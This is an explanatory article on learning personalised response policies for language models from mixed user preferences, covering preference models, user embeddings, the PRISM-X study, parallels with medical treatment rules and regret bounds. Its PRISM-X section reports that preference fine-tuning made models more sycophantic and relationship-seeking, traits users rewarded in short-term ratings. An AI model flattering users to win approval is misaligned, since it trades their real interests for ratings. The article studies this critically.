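# Learning personalised response policies from mixed preferences without overfitting subgroups

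## What is a personalised response policy?

A personalised response policy is a rule for how a language model answers, based on both the prompt and known or inferred information about the user. Two people who ask the same question about compound interest may then get different replies, such as a single figure for one and a worked derivation for the other. The alternative is a pooled policy, which developers train on everyone's data and apply to everyone in the same way.

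*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a standard feature of AI services that hundreds of millions of people use. How far to personalise, for whom and on what evidence is much less settled, and these questions are older than language models. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) describes the general problem as learning from past data a mapping from a person's characteristics to a decision. Its examples include a doctor referring patients for risky surgery, a company targeting offers and a government assigning students to programmes. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) points out that digital firms are particularly interested in these methods because they want to fit a product to each user.

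### From comparisons to a policy

A language model fresh from its first training continues text, and continuing text is not the same as answering well. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then collect comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. From many such picks the developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

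P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scoring function r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine how far apart two responses' scores are, but not either score itself, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A person who loves both answers and a person who can barely stand them may produce identical data.

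Next comes the policy itself, π(y | x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. Developers train it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this step, KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, aims at the same target without a separate reward model: it fits the policy's own probabilities to the comparisons.

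These formulas don't include the person who chose between the responses. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) call the implicit assumption preference uniformity, meaning that for a given prompt and pair of responses, every user has the same probability of preferring the first. They prove that an unrestricted reward model trained on many judgements of one pair reproduces the share of votes each response received, and they call this majority voting. The term is slightly inaccurate, because the reward model preserves the split and the minority loses out only at the next step, when the policy is optimised for the higher score. Li and colleagues also show that the pooled estimate always lies further from the smaller group's true preference than from the larger group's. With a split of 80 to 20, it lies four times as far away.

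### How user information enters

The simplest remedy is to describe the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Kirk and colleagues tried two versions. One gave the model demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status. The other added a short profile that GPT-4o wrote from the user's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

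Memory automates this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it selects what seems relevant to the reply. Users write custom instructions deliberately, but much of the rest accumulates as they chat. In retrieval, a search component fetches items about the user that suit the current prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a separate family of methods that can only be as good as the search.

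A learned user embedding represents a user as a block of numbers rather than words, and is trained on that user's own comparisons. In the version that Kirk and colleagues built on the method of Li and colleagues, the block takes up ten token positions in front of the prompt. The embedding of user i is a weighted mix of components that all users share, e_i = V · w_i, so each user's data also help shape other users' embeddings. A new user gets a generic embedding, e₀. To keep e₀ usable, the training objective puts weight α on predicting each choice with the user's own embedding and 1 − α on predicting it with e₀.

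The system can also route the user to a separate mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT mode that offers step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. OpenAI built the first version using only custom system instructions, so a separate mode doesn't require a separate model. A system can also route users who haven't asked to switch. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an experience that automatically applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The system bases its estimate on signals such as the general topics of a user's chats, the times of day they chat and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the estimate "is not perfect" and that adults placed in the wrong mode can leave it by verifying their age.

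A user type is a group of users for whom the same way of responding is best. Here, teenagers and adults are two user types. Users may declare their type, or the system may observe or infer it, and an inferred type may be wrong.

A pooled policy can still adapt to differences between users, because it can infer something about them from their prompts. Someone who asks about ejection fractions in a cardiologist's vocabulary will probably get an answer suited to a cardiologist, even without a user profile. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so their own pooled model, though trained on everyone's comparisons, can still learn patterns that suit particular users. User information is therefore useful only if it improves responses beyond what the policy can achieve from the prompt alone.

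### The parallel with medicine

Statisticians who study treatment rules, which assign a treatment from a patient's characteristics, face the same structure under other names.

| Medicine | Language model |
|---|---|
| Patient | User with a prompt |
| Age, biomarkers, history (X) | What the system knows or guesses about the user (X) |
| Treatment | Response, or style of response |
| Outcome, such as survival (Y) | Satisfaction, or a choice between responses (Y) |
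| Treatment rule | Response policy |
| One treatment for everyone | Pooled policy |

Potential outcomes are the central idea on both sides. Before treatment, each patient has one outcome that would follow the standard treatment, Y(0), and another that would follow the new one, Y(1). The doctor sees only one of them. Likewise, a user would report one level of satisfaction after a direct answer and another after a step-by-step one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explicitly apply this idea to preference data, with the prompt and the pair of responses shown as the treatment and the user's verdict as the outcome.

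Since nobody observes both outcomes for one person at one moment, analysts compare averages among similar people. The conditional effect is that average difference:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The best unrestricted rule gives the new treatment wherever τ(x) is above zero. Ma, Hobbs and Stingo (2015), in *Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology*, add that a doctor may want a margin. For a therapy with unknown long-term safety, they suggest that the rule might switch patients only if their response rate would rise by at least 0.1.

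Estimating τ(x) requires some knowledge of how the data were collected. The propensity is the probability that the collection process gave a person a particular treatment or response, which is one half in a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin. Overlap means that every kind of person had a real chance of receiving every option. If no novice ever received an answer full of jargon, we can't tell from the data alone how novices would have liked one.

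Chat logs pose a further problem because the same users write the prompts and judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive jargon-heavy answers and like them. These ratings show that experts like jargon, but an analyst could wrongly conclude that users in general do, because experts also ask the questions that elicit it. Medicine has a similar problem. As Ma and colleagues note, doctors often choose a treatment based on the patient's prognosis, so outside a randomised trial the patients on two drugs may differ before treatment starts.

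Some differences between people are no reason to treat them differently. Oncologists distinguish prognostic markers, which predict how a patient will fare whatever the treatment, from predictive markers, which indicate who will benefit from a particular treatment. A user's habit of rating every answer harshly is like a prognostic marker, because it doesn't help in choosing a response style. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment, notes that in the limiting case, where each treatment has the same effect on all patients, the best rule gives everyone the same treatment.

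A treatment that works better in some groups than in others may still not justify tailoring. Ma and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial in which the drug gefitinib prolonged the lives of non-smokers and did nothing for smokers. Giving it to everybody would achieve the same survival as giving it only to non-smokers, although side effects and cost might still matter. Tailoring improves the outcome itself only when the better option changes from one group to another, which is called a crossing effect, or a qualitative or disordinal interaction. *Quint*, a software package for finding subgroups in trials, looks for cases where treatment A is better in some groups and treatment B is better in others.

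### Two styles and two user types

Suppose a system can answer directly (style A) or step by step (style B). Its users fall into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. The outcome is satisfaction, and a score of 0.70 means that 70% of users are satisfied.

| | Share of users | Style A | Style B | Effect of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Minority | 20% | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
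| Everyone | 100% | 0.66 | 0.61 | −0.05 |

The conditional effects have opposite signs, so this is a crossing effect. The bottom row gives the value of each single-style policy, which is the average outcome if the policy were applied to the whole population. *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* uses the same definition to tailor the interval between donations for blood donors in the UK. Giving everyone direct answers has a value of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, and giving everyone step-by-step answers has a value of 0.61. The tailored policy, which gives direct answers to the majority and step-by-step answers to the minority, has a value of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.69.

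So tailoring adds 0.03 on average. The minority gains 0.15, and the majority gains nothing because it gets style A either way.

In this example there is no middle between the two styles, and the pooled policy suits four users in five as well as any policy could. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training produces responses that "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one". That may well happen with something like length, where a policy can settle in the middle, but it does not happen here. The paper also claims that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off, which holds in this example as long as the system knows each user's type.

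Regret is the value of the best policy in a given policy class, the set of rules from which the learner may choose, minus the value of the policy it learned. Regret therefore depends on the class. If the learner may choose only between A for all and B for all, A for all has a regret of zero. If the learner may also use the user's type, the same policy has a regret of 0.03. A developer could truthfully report zero regret while one user in five misses an improvement of 0.15. The limit on regret that Athey and Wager prove is also relative to a class chosen beforehand.

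These figures are exact because the example is invented. A real learner has only samples, which can show differences between groups that do not exist in the population. Subgroup overfitting means tailoring a policy to such differences, which are noise in the training data and do not appear in new data. Ma and colleagues report a case from breast cancer research. Researchers who divided patients into subgroups after the fact concluded that chemotherapy followed by tamoxifen offered a substantial benefit to postmenopausal women whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later studies did not reproduce the finding, and the effect was largely independent of receptor status.

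The same thing can happen to the 80%. Suppose an analyst splits them by a trait unrelated to style, such as the weekday they opened their accounts, and collects 25 verdicts on each style in every group. Every group truly prefers A by 0.10, but B will still come out ahead by chance in nearly one group in five. A policy that follows the apparent winner will give those users the style they like less, yet look well tailored when judged on the same data.

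### Where the parallel is weak

A cancer trial compares two or three treatments and may give each to hundreds of patients, whereas the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a typical dataset contains a tiny part of all possible prompts and responses, often with no more than one user's verdict on each, so overlap cannot realistically hold for individual texts. They therefore assume that a few underlying features, such as tone or conciseness, account for all of a text's effect on the user's verdict. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features. Styles A and B simplify responses in this way, but the simplification can go wrong. If direct answers in the data are nearly always short as well, the analyst cannot tell whether the majority likes directness or brevity.

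Users also come back, so the system makes repeated decisions for the same person. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) sets out a theory of such decisions from medicine. It uses a sequence of rules, each of which takes the patient's whole history so far and returns the next treatment. The analyst works out the last rule first and then moves backwards, so that every earlier choice allows for what will follow it. This fits chat only roughly. The tutorial assumes that all patients face their decisions at the same points in time and that none drops out, whereas users arrive when they please and may leave if they are dissatisfied. A user may also change type, as when a novice who has had a month of worked steps now wants only the answer. However, the system can try A on Monday and B on Tuesday with the same person, and so come close to seeing both potential outcomes,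 which a surgeon can never do.

The hardest difference to repair is in the outcome. A patient's survival does not depend on their opinion of the drug. The outcome in the hepatitis C study is a single number to maximise, so *Policy Learning with Observational Data* can leave patients' preferences out of the calculation. With language models, the preference is often the only outcome recorded, and people may prefer responses that do them little good. Kirk and colleagues found that training on preferences made their models more sycophantic, a trait that users rewarded in short-term ratings. ChatGPT for Teens may steer a teenager who asks for a quick answer towards the steps instead, because OpenAI designed that mode for learning. If the scores in the two-style example measured what users still knew a week later, the majority's 0.70 and 0.60 might well be reversed.

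## How much does tailoring gain over one good policy for everyone?

The most that tailoring can gain is the value of giving every user type its own best response, minus the value of the best single response for all. Write pₖ for the share of users who belong to type k, and μₖ(a) for their average outcome when they receive response a. The ceiling is then

G = Σₖ pₖ · maxₐ μₖ(a) − maxₐ Σₖ pₖ · μₖ(a)

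The first term is the average value when each type gets its own best response, and the second is the highest average value that a single response can achieve across all types. G cannot be negative, because a tailored policy can give every type the same response. In the two-style example, G is 0.69 − 0.66 = 0.03.

### When the ceiling is low

With only two responses, A and B, the formula becomes simpler. Take the types that do better with B, multiply each type's advantage by its share of users, and call the sum P. Do the same for the types that do better with A, and call that sum N. Giving everyone A forgoes P, and giving everyone B forgoes N. The best pooled policy accepts the smaller loss, so

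G = min(P, N)

In the example, P is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 and N is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

If no type does better with B, P and G are both zero, even if types differ in how strongly they prefer A. Suppose the majority prefers A by 0.40 and the minority prefers it by 0.01. A large enough study would easily detect that difference, but tailoring would gain nothing. The same holds for any number of responses. If one response is best for every type, both terms of the formula are based on that response, so they cancel.

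Crossing effects make G positive but not necessarily large. If the two effects stay at 0.10 and 0.15 while the minority grows, the ceiling rises to 0.06 when the minority makes up 40% of users, then falls because the pooled policy switches to B.

Tailoring gains even less over a pooled policy that reads the prompt. Suppose minority users phrase 75% of their prompts in technical language and majority users only 10%. A pooled policy can then answer technical prompts with B and all others with A, without a user profile. Its value is 0.6745, so knowing each user's type would add only 0.0155, about half of the original 0.03.

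A real system also makes mistakes about types and responses, so a tailored policy can end up worse than the pooled one.

### A test with 530 people

Kirk and colleagues compared personalised and pooled training by testing both with the people whose preferences they had trained on. In 2023, 1,500 people in a project called PRISM described how they wanted an AI to behave, talked to language models and rated the replies. About two years later, the researchers re-recruited 530 of them for a follow-up, PRISM-X. These participants were born in 52 countries, but nearly half lived in the UK or the US by then.

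Each participant tried four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personalised model had the same starting point and the same data, plus an embedding for each user.
- The prompted model was a Llama model without this extra training, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose system prompt described the user.

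Participants had four sets of conversations: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the original PRISM data did not cover. Each time, they wrote an opening prompt, saw four replies side by side and chose the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

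The two fine-tuned models differ only in the training objective. Take a comparison in which user u preferred response y₁ to y₂, and define

h(u) = log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

This measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, given the embedding of user u. Pooled training has no embedding and minimises the average of −log σ(β · h). Personalised training minimises the average of

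−α · log σ(β · h(u)) − (1 − α) · log σ(β · h(u₀))

where u₀ is a generic user. Kirk and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight (α = 0.5) and built the embeddings from ten shared components, which leaves only ten numbers to distinguish one person from another. This is a sensible precaution when the average person has supplied about 46 ratings, but it also keeps the personalised model close to the pooled one.

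| Model | First choice | Rating against generic | Rating against generic, adjusted for length | Weekly price against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted with user information | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Participants made their first choices after a single reply from each model. Choosing at random would give each model 25% of first choices. The prices are hypothetical because nobody could buy a subscription.

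Pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's lead in ratings. The remaining gap is 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. A statistical model of the rankings places the personalised model above the pooled one only 51% of the time.

Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. Technical errors affected about 7% of the conversations, and the pooled model had more of them than the others. Kirk and colleagues adjust for the errors statistically, but they also report smaller gaps when they discard the affected data. The gap is 0.9 points if they drop only the affected conversations, 0.7 if they drop every trial that contained one, and 0.4 if they drop every participant who had one.

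The prompted model did worse than the generic model, which knew nothing about the user. The researchers used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models, so this result does not show that memory fails in commercial assistants.

### Length and flattery

Much of the advantage of fine-tuning came from longer replies. The system prompts asked all the models for around 50 words, but first replies averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a small advantage over the generic one in first choices, the pooled model had no detectable advantage, and the prompted model's deficit disappeared.

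In ratings, the same adjustment halves the gap between the personalised and pooled models to about 0.7 points. That figure is harder to interpret because people may talk longer to a model they already like, so adjusting for the length of the whole conversation could remove part of a real preference.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. At equal length, each extra point on these scales went with an increase in participants' ratings of 2.3 points for sycophancy, 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity.

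If the associations were causal, extra sycophancy and relationship-seeking would account for roughly 1.8 points of the fine-tuned models' higher ratings, based on multiplying these figures. That is more than the whole gap between personalised and pooled training. The personalised model also had the highest average score on both traits. Some of what looks like a better fit to the individual may therefore be flattery that works on most people. Ratings given within an hour cannot show whether these traits serve users in the long run.

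### Simulated users

Researchers usually test personalisation on simulated users, because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details, self-description and stated preferences. In one version, it ranked the transcripts of the participant's own conversations. In the other, it held new conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

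The simulation matched real participants well on average but predicted individual preferences poorly. Its estimated strengths for the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with those from real participants, although the version that read transcripts put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. The simulated user named the participant's actual favourite in 40% of trials when it read the transcripts and in 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing.

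A model's position in the list also affected simulated users' rankings far more than real users' rankings. When GPT-4o held its own conversations as a simulated user, it ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the model in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users also flattered the models more, and their conversations were more alike than real people's. A simulation with these faults may be good enough to show that fine-tuning beats no fine-tuning, but it is poorly suited to measuring a gap of one or two points that depends entirely on differences between individuals.

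As a human benchmark, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given. The favourite matched in only 69% of trials, and tailoring cannot fit a preference that changes within a few minutes.

### Where users disagree more

The small gap in PRISM-X might be particular to its users and conversations. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with very different levels of disagreement. It measured how often a reward model correctly predicts which of two responses a given user prefers (guessing would score 0.50). The most accurate method overall was a reward-model version of Kirk and colleagues' approach, with a learned embedding for each user.

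| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which any users disagree | Each user's agreement with the majority | Pooled accuracy | Personalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The gain from tailoring ranges from 4 to 37 percentage points. Dong and colleagues explain this range by "room for personalisation", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and individual users' consistency. This gap is an empirical measure similar to G, but it allows for people who contradict themselves.

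P-SOUPS is close to the best possible case for tailoring. It is built from opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so a pooled model has almost nothing to learn. TL;DR's human annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, also disagreed about nearly half of the pairs, yet tailoring gained little. Each annotator sided with the majority more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they did not fall into stable opposing camps. Some of their disagreement may come from annotators contradicting themselves, which nobody measured in this dataset. The two large gains come from simulated users, who never contradict themselves, and no real population is that consistent.

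Gains can also be spread very unevenly across users. In a breakdown of Personal-LLM by user, three of the eight users account for more than three-quarters of the total improvement. One of them disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 0.35 accuracy, worse than guessing, and the personalised model raised this to 0.57. A model trained only on that user's data reached 0.71.

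Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, trained it further on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. With a separate model for each P-SOUPS user, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.82 on safety and from 0.84 to 0.77 on reasoning. With TL;DR, accuracy barely fell.

They call this loss the personalisation tax and put it at up to 20%. The name is misleading, because the pooled model, which isn't tailored to anyone, lost more. On P-SOUPS its accuracy fell to 0.70 on safety and 0.58 on reasoning, and on Personal-LLM it also did worse than the separate models on both measures. The damage seems to come from further training on narrow and conflicting preferences, whether or not the model is given information about whose they are.

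### The case for personal preferences

In a position paper of June 2026, Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences rather than aggregated ones. People legitimately differ in what helps them because of their expertise, culture and values, and aggregating their preferences means deciding whose count. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training will favour directness. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of them. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

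The 60–40 example is well chosen. If both groups care equally, tailoring can gain at most 40% of the effect, and no split between two groups can raise that limit above 50%. But most of the argument concerns how much people differ, which does not by itself raise G. Gains on LaMP do not establish how large G is in ordinary chat either, because one output for everybody is bound to do badly when the task is to write as a particular person would.

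Gârbacea argues that people satisfied with a pooled model cannot know what they are missing, because they have nothing to compare it with. PRISM-X gave 530 people that comparison, showing them a pooled and a personalised model side by side, and on average they hardly distinguished between the two. Gârbacea also expects pooling to produce a mediocre compromise, but Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training on people with contradictory preferences weakened the result for each of them.

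The reply's second point, that satisfaction figures hide variation, is stronger. The average gap of 1.46 points hides it too, since it could consist of a 7.3-point gap for one participant in five and none for the rest. The dissenting user in Personal-LLM shows that a pooled model can serve one person badly and still have a respectable average.

Whether tailoring helps minorities without making the majority worse off, as Gârbacea claims, depends on the method. In the Personal-LLM breakdown, the model with shared components was no worse than the pooled model for any user. Separate models for each user made worse predictions than the pooled model for two of the eight users, and on TL;DR they were slightly less accurate on average.

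To limit the risks, Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which models adapt tone, format and technical depth to the user but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. This is a reasonable rule about what to adapt, but the P-SOUPS result suggests that it is not enough by itself. The preferences in that dataset concern expertise, informativeness and style, all of which the rule permits, yet training on them still made the reward model worse at judging safety.

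PRISM-X may understate the gain from tailoring. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may be too weak to adapt well, and 46 ratings is not much data for learning a person's tastes. The pooled model was also a strong baseline, because it had learned from the same people and, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, may already have suited those who came back with similar topics.

This answer is fair, but not all of its points favour personalisation. More ratings per person should mainly help the personalised model. A stronger base model would help both the personalised model and the single policy, and it might narrow the gap between them because it could infer more about a user from the prompt alone. The word limit is probably the more serious handicap. A worked derivation does not fit into 50 words, so participants could not choose between a short answer and a full explanation, the choice on which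 user types are most likely to differ.

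## What do regret bounds promise, and to whom?

PRISM-X tested one way of tailoring on one group of people. A regret bound is a more general result, a mathematical limit on how much value a learner can lose by choosing a policy from n observations instead of from full knowledge of the population. It holds for every population that meets a few stated conditions, so a developer can calculate it before collecting any data.

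### Picking the option that did better

In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) asked how a planner should use a randomised experiment to choose treatments for people with different characteristics. Manski studied simple rules that divide people into groups and give each group the treatment that did better among its members. He judged these rules by their maximum regret, which is the largest expected regret across all the populations the planner considers possible.

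Take a single group with outcomes between 0 and 1, and suppose that n of its members receive each treatment. If the treatments truly differ by τ, choosing the worse one costs |τ| per person. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability of this mistake to e^(−nτ²), so

expected regret ≤ |τ| · e^(−nτ²) ≤ 0.43 / √n

The planner seldom misses a large difference, and a mistake about a tiny difference adds little regret. The worst case lies in between, at |τ| = 1/√(2n), and substituting that value into the middle expression gives the 0.43. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, use this bound to decide how many patients a trial needs.

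A worst-case bound usually overstates the regret in any particular case. In the earlier example of subgroup overfitting, with 25 verdicts on each style and a true difference of 0.10, the bound for each group is 0.086. The actual expected regret is about 0.02, because there is a nearly one-in-five chance of losing 0.10.

Judging policies by regret favours tailoring more than ordinary significance testing does. As Manski and Tetenov explain, trial planners conventionally allow a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is. Regret treats the two mistakes alike and weighs each by the loss it causes. Manski's 2003 working paper of the same title concludes that, by this standard, the prevailing use of personal characteristics in treatment choice is "too conservative". The argument is good if wrongly tailoring and wrongly treating everyone alike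 are equally bad. A developer who thinks users will resent being stereotyped has a reason to ask for stronger evidence before tailoring.

### Picking the best policy in a class

Choosing separately for every group soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, extended the idea to any sufficiently simple policy class. Their method, empirical welfare maximisation, estimates the value of every policy in the class and picks the one with the highest estimate.

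The analyst can estimate the value of a policy that nobody has ever used, because some people in the experiment happened to receive what the policy would have given them. The estimate averages their outcomes and weights each one by the inverse of its propensity:

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Yᵢ · 1{Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / eᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the option that person i received, the term in braces is 1 if Dᵢ matches the policy's choice and 0 if not, and eᵢ is the propensity of the option received. If a fair coin assigned the options, about half the people match any given policy and each of them counts double. Adding a constant to every outcome can change which policy scores highest in a finite sample, so coding ratings from 0 to 100 instead of −50 to 50 could alter the result. Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest subtracting the average outcome first.

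Their main theorem, as the 2017 working-paper version of *Who should be treated?* gives it, is

E[V(π*) − V(π̂)] ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

where π* is the best policy in the class, π̂ is the learned one, M is the range of the outcome, κ is the lowest propensity in the experiment, C is a fixed constant and v is the VC dimension of the class. If the experiment gave one style to only 5% of some users instead of half of them, the bound is ten times as large. The theorem requires known propensities, and Athey and Wager later obtained the same rate for data in which the analyst has to estimate them.

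The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of people whom its policies can divide between two options in every possible way. Suppose each policy gives style B to everyone whose account is older than some cutoff, and style A to everyone else. One person can get either style, depending on the cutoff. But with two people, no cutoff gives B to the newer account and A to the older one, so the dimension is 1.

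| Policy class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| The same style for everyone | 1 |
| Style B above a cutoff on account age | 1 |
| Style B above a cutoff on a weighted sum of ten characteristics | 11 |
| A free choice for each of K user types | K |
| A free choice for each combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics | 1,024 |

The dimension depends on how flexibly the policies in a class can use the characteristics, as well as on how many characteristics there are. With the same ten characteristics, the last class needs about 93 times as much data as the weighted sum for the same bound. For decision trees, Athey and Wager show that complexity grows roughly with the number of leaves, which can double at each level, but only with the logarithm of the number of characteristics available for the splits.

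### Why the bound holds

The proof has two steps. First, split the regret into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value. The other two are estimation errors, and neither can exceed the largest error for any policy in the class. Regret is therefore at most twice that largest error. If the analyst has estimated the value of every policy in the class to within 0.01, the learned policy's value is within 0.02 of the best policy's.

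The second step limits that largest error. For one policy fixed in advance, the error shrinks like 1/√n. But a search through many policies tends to pick those whose estimates happen to be too high, which is how subgroup overfitting arises. The largest error therefore depends on how many different ways the class can sort the n people in the data. With no restrictions, the class can sort them in 2ⁿ ways, so some policy will fit any noise perfectly. A class of dimension v can sort them in only about nᵛ ways, which limits the largest error to the order of √(v/n).

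Some restriction on the rules is unavoidable. In *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, Tetenov (2017) cites a result by the economist Jörg Stoye that if a characteristic varies continuously and the planner allows any rule, maximum regret does not fall as the sample grows. The better treatment could switch between any two people in the data, so the planner could learn nothing from them about people in between. Free-text user profiles pose a similar problem, since hardly any two are the same.

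### Why rough estimates can be enough

The proof does not require an accurate estimate of each conditional effect. According to Athey and Wager, a key insight of Kitagawa and Tetenov's work is that a learner can reliably find a nearly best policy in the class without accurately modelling all the effects.

Accurate effect estimates would be sufficient for low regret. Mo and Liu (2021), in *Efficient Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, prove that the regret of a rule that follows estimated effects is at most twice the average error in those estimates, taking the treatment with the largest error. But errors are harmless unless they change the decision. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) uses the fact that a wrong decision requires an error at least as large as the effect. In the two-style example, the majority's true effect is −0.10. An estimate of −0.30 is further from the truth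 than +0.01 but still gives the majority the right style, while +0.01 gives them the wrong one, with a regret of 0.10 each.

This is also why it can be better to search for a good policy directly than to model the effects and then act on the model. *Chiseling* (2025) notes that if the model has the wrong functional form, a rule based on its estimates may never approach the best one, even with unlimited data. Tetenov compares several rules on data from 11,204 adult applicants to a US job training programme. Each rule uses only years of education and previous earnings, and the outcome is earnings over 30 months.

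| How the analyst chose the rule | Share offered training | Estimated gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a linear regression | 100% | $1,157 |
| Best pair of cutoffs | 93% | $1,277 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 |
| Follow a flexible (kernel) regression | 82% | $1,867 |

The regression in the first row could have produced the rule in the third, since both are linear, but it did not identify the group that training seemed to harm. The evidence for that group is weak, because $1,157 is well within the 95% interval for the best linear rule ($592 to $2,225). The analysts also used the same data to choose the rules and evaluate them, so more flexible rules would tend to have higher estimates even if everyone benefited equally from training. This is a particular concern for the $1,867 estimate.

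### Two user types or two hundred

A policy that chooses freely for each of K user types has VC dimension K, so its regret bound scales as √(K/n), where n is the number of data points. Keeping the same bound when going from 2 types to 200 takes 100 times as much data.

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and every type supplies the same number of verdicts on each of two styles. Under Manski's version of the bound, an expected regret of at most 0.01 then requires 1,840 verdicts per style and type, each from a different user.

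| User types | Users needed for a bound of 0.01 | Bound with 7,360 users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,360 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 73,600 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 736,000 | 0.10 |

In the two-style example, tailoring can gain at most 0.03 over the best pooled policy. A developer with 7,360 users and 200 types would have a regret bound of 0.10, so the tailored policy could still do considerably worse than the pooled one.

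Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that no method can improve on this scaling in every population. For any method, some population exists in which its expected regret is at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n), provided that n is at least 16 times v. To show this, they consider v types whose effects are equally large but may be positive or negative. Each type contributes about n/v observations, so chance alone moves its estimated effect by roughly √(v/n). If the true effects are of that size, nobody can reliably tell whether they are positive or negative, and any method will get a fixed share of the types wrong.

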